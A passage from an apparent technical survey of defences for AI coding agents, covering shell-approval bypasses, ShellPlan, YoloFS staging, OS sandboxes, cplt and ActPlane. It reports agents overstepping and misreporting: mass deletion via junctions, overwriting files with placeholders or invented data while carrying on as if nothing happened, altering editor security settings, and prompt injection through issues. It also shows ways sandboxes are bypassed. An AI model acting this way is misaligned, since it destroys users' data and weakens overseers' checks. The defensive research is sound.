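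Public security reports suggest that the problem is common. Li counted 171 advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways around shell approval in coding agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for 113 of them. The other 58 are spread over ten mainstream products, so it would be hard to blame them on one careless vendor. Advisory counts partly reflect how hard people have looked for flaws, so they can't be used to rank the products by safety. They also don't show how often anyone used the flaws.

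### Approval and the sandbox

If a checker approves the wrong command, a sandbox may still contain the damage, but only if the approved command runs inside it. In Codex's rules, OpenAI defines the decision "allow" as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." Allowing a command therefore removes both the prompt to the developer and the sandbox's limits on what the command can reach.

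Li tested how this affects users who choose Codex's read-only sandbox. On 55 commands whose harmful effect came from a program's arguments, the sandbox alone prevented every lasting change to files. When rules allowed common inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands matched a rule and would have run without the sandbox. Li confirmed in live sessions with a smaller set of commands that the sandbox never started.

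OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own use of such rules. They let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval so that Codex can move quickly through routine work. Some of these commands need access that a sandbox would block. For example, one rule lets Codex view pull requests on GitHub, which requires a network connection.

Even so, I think the two decisions should be separate, as Li recommends. A checker that reads only a command's text will sometimes be wrong, and the sandbox is most useful in those cases. If a command needs the network, the team can give it access to one address and keep the other limits. In the web shop, a rule that lets the agent run the tests without asking shouldn't also give those tests access to the developer's other projects.

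### How ShellPlan removes the second reading

Li proposes replacing the usual checker with ShellPlan, which compiles the text once into a plan. The plan lists each command with its program, arguments, variable settings and redirections, and records how the commands connect. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash's language, and it requires every program's name to appear literally in the text. If it can't compile a command, it escalates, meaning it refuses to run the command and refers it to the developer.

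ShellPlan then checks the plan against the team's policy. For 20 common utilities, it also uses a positive specification that lists the accepted options and number of arguments. ShellPlan escalates anything the specification doesn't list. Li found this step necessary because an earlier prototype without specifications allowed 32 of the 55 commands that did harm through their arguments. ShellPlan also inspects a repository's configuration before running Git, since it can name other programs for Git to start.

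If the plan passes, ShellPlan runs it without a shell. It expands the patterns and variables itself and checks the resulting arguments again. It then opens the redirection targets and starts each program with `execve`, the system call that runs a program. It leaves the operating system's sandbox unchanged.

Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan would escalate the line-counting command because it writes an output file. If the policy allowed writing in the project, ShellPlan would put `wc`, its arguments and `counts.txt` into the plan. It would then expand the pattern, check the two filenames as arguments to `wc`, confirm that `counts.txt` still resolves to the approved location, and start `wc`. If a third matching file appeared before the pattern was expanded, `wc` would count its lines too, but ShellPlan would have checked its name first.

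ShellPlan can still misinterpret a command. In one test, its output differed from what Bash would have printed. But this kind of error affects both the check and the execution, so the user gets a wrong result rather than an unchecked command.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan, with proof sketches in the main text and full proofs in an appendix.

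By the first theorem, called single interpretation, ShellPlan never passes any part of a command's text to a shell, whether it escalates or admits the command. If it escalates the command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets. It may run only a few fixed, read-only probes to make its decision. If it admits the command, every process it starts directly is either one of those probes or a program from the plan that passed every check.

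This theorem concerns which programs ShellPlan starts, and a program can do a great deal after it starts. The second theorem, effect containment, therefore limits what the programs do. It applies only if every program in the plan has a specification, and it rests on two assumptions:

- The environment variables that ShellPlan inherits, the configuration outside the project and the programs outside the project are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files inside the project.
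- Each program behaves as its specification describes. With accepted arguments, it interprets its options as ShellPlan does, writes no files apart from a few known exceptions, and starts other programs only if trusted configuration tells it to. The probes write no files and start no programs.

Under these assumptions, the only processes that run are the programs in the plan, the probes and any helpers that trusted configuration starts. Apart from any files those helpers change, the only files that change are approved redirection targets, temporary files from `sort` and Git's index of the project's files.

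The second assumption depends on how real programs behave, so Li had to test it. ShellPlan matched the programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value for all 1,213 options tested. An earlier round of testing had found nine mismatches. The result applies to the versions Li tested, so a team with different versions would have to repeat the tests.

Neither theorem protects secrets. Li treats reading files outside the project as out of scope, so an allowed command could still print a private file into the conversation with the model.

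### What ShellPlan stopped and what it cost

In Li's main experiment, ten models each attempted 19 tasks, nine with a hidden attack and ten without. The experiment compared ShellPlan against having no gate, against the checker from Roo Code (another coding agent), and against a language model acting as a judge. No human was available to approve commands, so an escalated command failed and the agent had to find another way.

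| Gate | Attack runs that succeeded | Benign tasks completed | Median time spent in the gate per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

Zero in 90 runs is impressive, although the 95% confidence interval extends to 4.1%. The judge stopped most attacks and left more of the benign work intact, but it added about six seconds to a typical task and offers no guarantee comparable to the theorems.

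ShellPlan mainly reduced the number of benign tasks that weaker models completed. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed 56 of their 60 benign tasks, compared with all 60 without a gate. The other four completed 18 of 40, down from 33. When ShellPlan refused a command, the strong models usually found another way to write it.

The drop in completions also depends on the choice of tasks. Four of the ten benign tasks were designed to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and they account for 15 of the 19 lost completions. On the six ordinary development tasks, completions fell only from 53 to 49 out of 60.

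Commands from real agent sessions give a better idea of how often ShellPlan would require manual approval in daily use. Li set the test procedure in advance and used 60 recorded sessions. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In the other 12, from the agent OpenHands, it admitted 0 of 108. Every command in those 12 sessions began by changing to the project's directory, and ShellPlan can't yet track the current directory. Li plausibly describes this as a missing feature that an extension could add. Until then, a team using OpenHands would have to approve all such read-only steps by hand.

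Test runs are a more basic limitation. ShellPlan can start pytest, npm or make if the team's policy permits it, but these programs run project code, so the containment theorem doesn't cover them. When Li added pytest to the permitted programs for the SWE-bench sessions, 44 of the 398 admitted commands had effects that the read-only policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs. These effects were not necessarily harmful, since test runners routinely write caches and temporary files. But steps 1 and 4 of the discount fix, the most important commands in the example, are test runs, so ShellPlan guarantees only that the right test runner starts.

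Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI as an MCP tool and turned off the built-in shell. ShellPlan interprets each command and runs it itself, unlike a gateway that only forwards shell commands. It escalated all five attacks in the read-only test. However, its commands ran under an unprivileged account outside Codex's sandbox, so the test doesn't show how well ShellPlan and the sandbox would work together.

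All of this comes from a preprint in which Li designed the defence, chose the attacks and judged the results. Li's own reviews of the code found eight security flaws in the first version and six in the second. The third version, which produced the results above, still had one known case in which a command could write to repository metadata. I find the argument for a single reading convincing even without these numbers, because the design rules out a whole class of disagreement. I'll have less confidence in the zeros until people who didn't build ShellPlan have tried to break it.

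### Judging an action instead of a command

Another approach is to avoid shell text where possible. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that judges typed actions, such as "copy this file to that folder". The agent can submit an action in this form, with absolute paths and typed arguments, or send an ordinary command, which a separate component translates before the gate judges it. The gate doesn't allow commands that this component can't translate, such as pipelines.

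Approval in Jing's design produces a single-use credential tied to the exact files, the full argument list and a fingerprint of the content. If any of these changes between the decision and the action, the credential becomes invalid. This handles the late arrival of `march.csv` more strictly than ShellPlan does.

The gate gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test. Jing points out that rules can be tuned to pass such a test, so he also put 50 deliberate defects into the gate, and the tests detected 46 of them. In a separate experiment with 65 test programs and commands, 25 escaped their limits without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked nothing harmless. This is also a preprint by a single author about his own system, with far fewer cases than Li used.

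Typed actions could give up some of the savings that Fan and colleagues measured for shell-only agents, and they don't make the test runner any easier to judge. Jing's gate can use a fingerprint of a program's contents to confirm that the right test runner is about to start, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the tests and packages the runner then loads.

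## What has to be controlled when an agent reads and writes files?

Because a command's text reveals so little about its effects, a team may prefer to set rules for the files themselves. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Harm occurred in 158 of the reports, and another 49 demonstrated an attack. In 44% of these 207 cases the agent damaged files by writing to them, in 39% it deleted files, and in 17% it leaked secrets. These figures show what kinds of damage agents do, but they don't measure how often it happens, because people are more likely to publish dramatic failures than dull ones.

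### What reading exposes

Reading a file can bring hostile instructions into the model's input and send private data to the model provider, even if the agent changes nothing.

Rules about paths do little against hostile instructions, because the agent has to read unfamiliar text to do its job. To fix the web shop's discount codes, for example, it may have to read a bug report from a customer the team doesn't know. Zhong and colleagues found that prompt injection contributed to the problems described in 21 of the 290 reports, through project files, GitHub issues and web pages. The team can't keep all such text out, so it has to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

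Path rules work better for private data. The agent doesn't need the shop's customer records to fix a discount, so the team can block it from reading them. Without such a rule, an agent may search much further than its task requires. In one report, a user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the entire home directory. The rule also has to cover the programs the agent starts, since a test could load the customer records too. Credential files are harder because the agent's programs often need the secrets in them.

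### What writing can destroy

Some harnesses already have separate rules for reading and writing. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, the built-in file tools of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot could read the project freely but needed approval to write to it. The file tools in Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor could do both without approval. These policies don't apply to shell commands, which contributed to the problem in 77 reports.

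The most common kind of damage was overwriting or emptying files, which a rule that only restricts deletion would miss. Agents replaced working source files with placeholders and real data with invented data. Such damage can be hard to notice because the file is still there. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Limiting writes to the project folder would also leave the project itself exposed, because the agent needs to write there. Harm reached beyond the project in 42% of cases and stayed inside it in the rest. Users may turn off rules that are too strict. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

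### Why a path is not a file

A rule about files usually names a path, such as `shop/tests`. The operating system looks up each part of the path in turn and can end up somewhere the text doesn't suggest. The name `..` leads to the folder above. A symbolic link contains another path, which the operating system then follows. Windows also has junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other folders on the same computer.

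Suppose the web shop's `tests/data` folder is a symbolic link to a folder of real customer orders elsewhere on the machine. A checker that compares only the text of paths would let the agent overwrite `tests/data/january.csv` and destroy real orders, because the path starts with the name of a permitted folder. To prevent this, the checker has to follow the link and apply its rule to the file's actual location.

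A hard link is harder to detect, because it gives a file a second name with the same status as the first. Following the path doesn't reveal the other name, so the checker has to look at the identifier that the filesystem assigns to the file.

Developers often redirect folders for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk, so a machine's real layout can differ from what an agent expects. According to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user had moved several Windows folders to a second drive before Codex deleted about 240 GB there. The post doesn't establish that the redirection caused the deletion.

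### The gap between check and use

Following links still isn't enough if the path is looked up twice. The harness may look up a path, find that it leads into the project and approve the write, but the operating system looks up the path again when the file tool opens it. If another process has replaced one of the folders with a link in between, the write goes to a file the harness didn't approve. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

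This can happen without an attacker, because a package installer, a switch to another Git branch or a second agent working in the same folder can rearrange files. The gap usually lasts only milliseconds, but if the harness asks for approval, it lasts until the developer answers.

Checking again just before the write shortens the gap between check and write but doesn't close it. A safer program opens the file without changing it, checks what it has opened and then writes through the same handle (the operating system's reference to an open file), which still refers to that file even if the path changes. On Linux, deleting a file removes its name from a folder, so the program has to hold the checked folder open and delete the name from there. A sandbox can avoid the second lookup by having the operating system apply the rule when the file is accessed.

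### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar covered it on 25 September in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the developer's account survives in press reports.

The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called a mirror, and the agent first had to remove the old mirror.

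The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions that led to the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the most technical summary of the post, reports that Claude Code wrote its own Python script for the cleanup. The script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted files in the live project. It deleted 55,550 files, including the 7,332 it was meant to delete.

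If this account is accurate, the agent had anticipated the danger but checked for only one kind of link. The junctions already existed when it checked, so the failure did not depend on anything changing between the check and the deletion. A checker that looked only for the mirror's path in the command would have approved the cleanup, but a rule against deleting anything actually located outside the mirror would have stopped it.

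The script also deleted most of the local Git data, including the stored file contents and the history. Git's index, its list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths but without the contents needed to restore them. Even an intact repository could have restored only a fraction of the lost files, because Git didn't track the rest. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) rightly concludes that a local repository is no substitute for an independent backup. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, the developer didn't disclose how many files could be recovered.

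All these reports rely on one deleted post, and none includes an independent examination of the computer. The explanation is plausible, though, because Windows treats junctions and symbolic links differently. Similar accidents can happen without links. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which two uses of the same variable name conflicted.

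### Files that become instructions later

Even a write to exactly the intended file can have effects that the check doesn't cover. Some files are only data when the agent writes them, but another program later loads them and does what they specify:

| File | When a program loads it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build script or test configuration | At the next build or test run | Run commands as the developer, or as a colleague who downloads the project |
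| Pipeline definition | After a push | Run commands on the pipeline's machine, using its credentials |
| Editor tasks and settings | When the developer opens the project or starts a task | Run commands outside the harness, or turn off the editor's own warnings |
| The agent's settings | At the start of the next session, or sooner | Change permission rules, hooks or the list of MCP servers |

Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents changing an editor's security settings in projects where they could write freely. In another report, an injected instruction gave an attacker lasting access. Agents can also do damage by mistake. One agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the configuration and access tokens of every other server.

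Source code also runs eventually, so the difference is one of degree. In the web shop, the agent's change to the discount code first runs in the tests, under the same account as the agent's other commands. A change to the pipeline definition runs on another machine with credentials the agent doesn't have, and in some setups before anybody reviews it. A change to the harness's settings can weaken every later check, which breaks Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper proof.

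The team can ask whether loading a file would let the agent do something it couldn't do directly. If so, permission to write the file also lets the agent use somebody else's authority, and the rule should be stricter than for ordinary code. The agent has no good reason to change its own permission rules during a bug fix, so the team can refuse that outright. For pipeline definitions and editor tasks, the harness can show the developer each change and ask for approval. The same rules should apply if the agent creates one of these files or replaces one by moving another file into its place.

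Build scripts are harder to classify. An agent that can run the project's tests can already run its own code on the developer's machine, so a stricter rule on editing build scripts adds little protection there. The rule still protects colleagues and the pipeline, which will run the same scripts later. But adding a library often requires changing a build file, so refusing every such change would block ordinary work. A list of sensitive files also becomes incomplete whenever the project adopts a new tool with its own settings.

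### Keeping changes apart until the user accepts them

Another approach is to let the agent write but delay the effect on the real files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the original files. It stages each change, storing it separately until the user commits it. The agent's commands read the changed files, so work can continue. Staging also delays the effects in the table above. For example, the developer's editor can't load a staged change to its settings because it still uses the original file.

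YoloFS keeps the contents of new and changed files in a separate store. An in-memory map called the override tree records whether each changed path now leads to a file in that store, an original file or nothing.

Suppose the web shop's agent edits `cart.js`, deletes `old.js` and renames the `images` folder to `assets`. YoloFS copies `cart.js` into the store before the edit and points the file's path to the copy. It marks `old.js` as absent without deleting the original. For the rename, it points `assets` to the original `images` folder and marks `images` as absent, so it doesn't copy any pictures.

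A journal records every change to this map. When the agent finishes, YoloFS replays the journal and compares the result with the original files. The developer sees one modified file, one deleted file and one renamed folder. Committing applies these changes to the originals and aborting discards them, but the agent cannot do either.

### Undoing a single command

An agent that tries to repair damage from one of its own commands can make things worse by running more commands. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent, while trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

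YoloFS gives the agent a safer way to return to an earlier state. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes a file already in the store, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one. Each journal entry records what the path pointed to before the change. YoloFS can therefore list the effects of one command by reading only the entries between two markers.

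To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the override tree by replaying the entries that led to that state. It also keeps the abandoned entries, so the user can still see what went wrong and the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake.

Older tools provide only some of this. Git skips files on the project's ignore list, and an agent can delete the Git history, as happened in the September case. OverlayFS, a standard Linux filesystem that also keeps changes in a separate layer, must copy an entire original file to rename it. In the researchers' test, it also slowed down as snapshots accumulated and failed after about 50.

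### Rules for access that can't be undone

A snapshot can't make the model forget a password, so YoloFS also checks access before it happens. A user can give each path one of five settings:

- `allow` permits reading and writing.
- `read-only` permits reading and refuses writing.
- `write-ask` permits reading and asks the user before a write.
- `ask` asks the user before any access.
- `deny` refuses all access.

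A path without its own setting takes the setting of the nearest folder above it. The web shop could use `allow` for the project, `write-ask` for the pipeline definition, `read-only` for the agent's settings and `deny` for the customer records.

When a setting requires YoloFS to ask the user, it pauses the process mid-access and shows the path, operation and process name. If nobody answers in time, it denies access. The user sees which file the program is actually trying to open and doesn't have to predict it from the command's text. Only the user can answer or change the settings.

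### How well staging worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some of the commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source the agent couldn't read. With YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of the changed files after each command, but no prompt told it to look for damage. These were the results:

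| Agent | Outcome in 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8 and left it staged for the user in 3 |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10 and asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot CLI | Did the damage in 10 and asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9 and failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex CLI | Asked the user in all 11 |

Codex showed the user the command in its questions but not the command's hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it. In the three tasks that Claude didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and Claude took this for normal deployment. YoloFS still left the real files unchanged, but the test didn't measure whether a person would have noticed the problem during the final review.

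The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so a summary of the changes was easy to read. In a separate performance test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files, too many for any developer to check one by one. A review of a session that size would have to pick out deletions, changes outside the project and changes to files that other programs load as instructions.

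Staging barely slowed ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS and completed every task, so the gain in convenience depends on the harness. File reads and writes stayed within about 2% of the speed of Ext4, the underlying Linux filesystem, and the kernel test took 3.5 seconds longer.

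The researchers told the agents to use shell commands in the 112 tasks. The results therefore don't show how well YoloFS handles changes made by a harness's own file tools, which run outside the shell. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so it could not have helped the Windows developer. A similar system for Windows would have recorded the 48,218 deletions and left the files in place.

### What undo can't reverse

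Once the user commits the changes, YoloFS no longer protects the originals, and recovery depends on other copies. Zhong and colleagues found that, among the reports with a known outcome, users couldn't fully recover in 40%, while 29% required substantial work and 31% were easy to fix. Software that searches a disk for deleted files isn't a dependable fallback. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, describes a case where such software found the filenames on a solid-state drive but not the contents, because the drive had already erased them. A backup is more useful if the agent's account can't write to it.

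Restoring files also can't retrieve anything that has left the computer. If the agent has sent a customer list to another server, the recipient still has it after a rollback. The same applies to text that the harness has sent to the model provider. A leaked password remains usable until somebody replaces it.

Rolling back files can leave the code incompatible with a remote database. Suppose the web shop's agent runs a script that changes the database's structure, then updates the code to match. If the developer aborts the session, YoloFS restores the old code but not the old database, and the shop may stop working. The team would have to stop the script before it reached the database or have a separate way to reverse the change there.

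## What can the operating system enforce that a tool check cannot?

A program must make a system call to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. When the web shop's agent runs `npm test`, the harness can check only those two words, but the kernel receives a request for every file the tests try to open and every connection a package tries to make, and it can refuse any of these requests. Limits in the kernel continue to apply after a permitted test runner starts to execute project code, which is the point at which ShellPlan's containment guarantee ends.

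### How limits pass to child processes

A sandbox sets limits on a process before the process runs any of the agent's code. Any new process it starts has the same limits, and neither process can remove them. OpenAI says that in Codex, every command starts in the sandbox and all its descendants stay there. In the web shop, the limits on npm also apply to the test runner, any hostile package the tests load, and any program that package starts.

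Operating systems offer several ways to do this:

| Mechanism | How it limits a process |
|---|---|
| seccomp (Linux) | The kernel runs a filter on each system call. The filter can refuse whole types of call, such as opening a network connection, but it can't read the path in a request to open a file. |
| Landlock (Linux) | The process gives up access to all files except those in listed folders. Newer kernels can also limit which network ports it uses. |
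| bubblewrap (Linux) | The process starts with its own view of the computer, which contains only chosen folders and may have no network. |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The kernel compares file, network and other operations with a profile of rules. |
| Container | The process has its own files, process list and network, but shares the host's kernel. |
| Virtual machine | The process runs on a separate kernel, on simulated hardware. |

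Developers often combine these mechanisms because each covers only part of the problem. In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). It now uses bubblewrap instead of Landlock by default (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*).

Windows had no ready equivalent, so OpenAI built a sandbox from other Windows features. InfoQ (2026) describes two versions. The first runs commands under the developer's account with a restricted token, which records what a process may do, and lets them write only to listed folders. The second creates separate Windows accounts for the agent's commands and uses firewall rules to control their network access. Separate accounts also let Windows distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's.

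Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it could let a process escape, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises running agents' workloads in isolated environments such as virtual machines. But a stronger boundary doesn't protect the data inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

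### What Claude Code and Codex turn on by default

Claude Code and Codex both include a sandbox for shell commands, but only Codex turns it on by default. The table compares Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 with OpenAI's from May 2026:

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
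| Network | No domains allowed at first; the user or a second model decides on new ones | Off |
| Files protected inside the project | The harness's and editor's settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration | All Git data and the harness's settings |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Its own Windows sandbox |

Below the first row, the Claude Code column assumes the user has turned on the sandbox. Both products protect some of the files that another program would later load as instructions. Codex goes further by making Git's whole data folder read-only, so the commit in step 5 of the discount fix has to run outside the sandbox, normally with the user's approval.

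Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access. A hostile package in the web shop's tests could read the developer's keys, and only the network limit would stop it from sending them out. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits.

The sandbox can also stop applying without anyone intending it. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside, and a rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Li criticised the same link between approval and the sandbox in Codex. Administrators can prevent both problems in Claude Code by making it exit when the sandbox can't start and by turning off retries outside the sandbox. In Codex, a user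 who turns on network access gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate feature that filters destinations.

Some ordinary tools don't work in these sandboxes. Docker, which many projects use to start a test database, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic lets users list commands to run outside it. Anthropic warns that these commands have the user's full access and that the agent may be able to write the files they act on, so each exception needs careful thought.

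Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for unattended work because it covers only shell commands. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a beta research preview, puts the same kind of boundary around the whole harness. On macOS, the runtime checks protected paths at each write, so it also covers repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths when the session starts and doesn't protect anything created later.

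### How cplt combines file, environment and network limits

navikt's *cplt* is an open-source sandbox from NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, which publishes its software under the name navikt. It puts the whole agent in a sandbox, including its file tools, and works with GitHub Copilot CLI, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several others. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux.

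The file limits let the agent work in the project but block the folders where developers usually keep SSH keys and cloud credentials. Inside the project, they block common secret files, such as `.env` files and private keys, and stop the agent from writing Git hooks. The agent also can't run programs from the system's temporary folders, where malware often saves a file before running it.

The second set of limits applies to environment variables, the named values that a process inherits from the program that started it. Developers often keep passwords and tokens in them, so blocking files alone would leave these secrets readable. cplt passes on only variables from an approved list and removes most of those whose names end in words such as `_TOKEN` or `_PASSWORD`. It also sets variables that stop package managers from automatically running the scripts that come with new packages.

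cplt permits network connections only on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS, and blocks connections to other services on the same computer. A proxy records the domains the agent contacts and can apply a user's list of permitted or forbidden domains. No list is set by default, so the agent can reach any HTTPS server. cplt therefore relies mostly on hiding secrets from the agent, whereas Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most secrets and relies on blocking unknown destinations. A team that wants both protections could use cplt's strict preset, which allows only listed domains and forces traffic through the proxy, although navikt notes that forcing traffic through the proxy was still incomplete on Linux.

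A team can commit its own policy to the repository. cplt applies the policy's prohibitions automatically, but the developer has to approve anything that would widen access. cplt reads the policy from the latest commit, so an agent can't change the rules just by editing the file.

These limits interfere with normal development in many small ways. Packages that need an installation script may fail, Docker doesn't work, and programs can't reach a local test server until the developer adds an exception. For projects that use Gradle, a Java build tool, navikt recommends turning on three exceptions, one of which it labels dangerous. It also lists gaps in its own protection, such as the agent still being able to change an editor's task definitions, files that run later with more authority.

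All of this comes from the developers, who are candid about gaps, but their account isn't an independent test. At least one of their comparisons also conflicts with current documentation. They state that Codex can't filter domains, but OpenAI documents an optional feature that does.

### Rules that depend on context

Fixed limits can't take into account why the agent is making a request, because a system call doesn't include the reason. Adding a line to the developer's shell start-up file is reasonable if the user asked the agent to change how their terminal starts, but suspicious if the user asked it to fix a discount code.

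Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied how often this matters. They collected the instruction files for agents in 64 popular GitHub repositories and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning that they required, prohibited or set conditions on something the agent does. The researchers then sorted the policies by what a program would need to observe to enforce them:

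| What enforcement needs to observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the computer can detect | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One action | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several actions or a flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Most of the policies (83%) concern something a program could observe. Of these, only 26% name everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% depend on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite, and 9% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Rules about several actions are the hardest to enforce, because 95% of them need project or task context. At least one such rule appears in 81% of the repositories.

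These percentages describe popular, recent projects, many of them about AI agents. Language models did the initial sorting, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements and confirmed the labels. The shares could easily differ in a bank or a small web shop, but there too, nobody could enforce "run the tests" until somebody decided what counts as the tests.

### How ActPlane enforces a rule

Zheng and colleagues' answer is to let the agent write the rule and the kernel enforce it. The agent has already read the project, so it can usually find out which command runs the tests. Their system, ActPlane, works on Linux. Adapted to the web shop, one of the paper's rules would look like this:

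```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test before committing."
```

The rule prevents the agent from committing unless the tests have passed since its last change to a JavaScript file. ActPlane enforces it in these steps:

1. A compiler turns the rule into a compact table and loads it into an engine in the kernel. The engine uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel when certain events happen.
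2. The engine marks the agent's process, and every process it starts gets the same mark. It therefore applies the rule whether the agent runs Git directly or a script does.
3. When one of these processes writes a JavaScript file, the engine records that the project needs a new test run. If `npm test` later finishes without an error, the engine records that the condition is met. Another edit cancels it again.
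4. If Git starts a commit while the condition isn't met, the engine ends that process.
5. The harness gives the model the reason in the last line of the rule, so the model knows what to do next.

A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses the system call before it happens, `kill` ends the process just after the operation, and `notify` sends the model a message but lets the action go ahead.

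ActPlane uses labels to control where data goes. A rule might give the label "customer" to the shop's customer records and forbid anything with that label from reaching the network. A process that reads a file adds the file's labels to its own, and any file it then writes to gains all of the process's labels. If one program copies customer names into a report and another tries to upload the report, the engine blocks the upload even though the second program never opened the original records.

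The labels show only that data may have moved. A process that reads the customer file and then writes an unrelated log still passes the label to the log. ActPlane doesn't remove labels by default, so in a long session more and more harmless files could become subject to the rule. Only the author of a rule, or an authority above the author, should be able to clear its labels, because otherwise the agent could remove a restriction by declaring the data harmless.

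### Inherited rules that the agent can't weaken

Letting an agent write its own rules would be dangerous if it could also relax the user's. ActPlane avoids this by organising processes into domains. If D is a domain, its policy is everything in its parent's policy plus its own additions:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

An agent can add a rule for itself or for a second agent it starts, but a kernel check rejects any change to a rule the agent inherited. The check also rejects additions designed to meet the exception in an inherited rule. Millstone and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their proxy, where an agent's policy can only narrow what the data owner allows.

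A rule that the user loads before the agent starts still applies if a hostile instruction takes control of the agent, but a rule that the agent writes during its work helps only against honest mistakes, since a manipulated agent could write a useless rule or none at all. For the web shop, the team should load the rule about customer records in advance and could let the agent write the rule about tests.

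### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether a model could write such rules. GPT-5.5 produced rules that compiled for all 607 policies that ActPlane is designed to cover, for about three cents each. The main experiment shows that many of the rules that compiled were still wrong.

In that experiment, the researchers chose 38 policies and created five recorded sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the policy and three broke it. The violations happened directly in a tool call, inside a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each session with different checks and let the agent continue for up to five steps:

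| Check | Violations corrected | Compliant sessions handled correctly | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reviews each tool call | 44 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns on tool calls | 38 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 of 114 | 52 of 76 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 75 of 76 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 58 of 76 | 75.8% |

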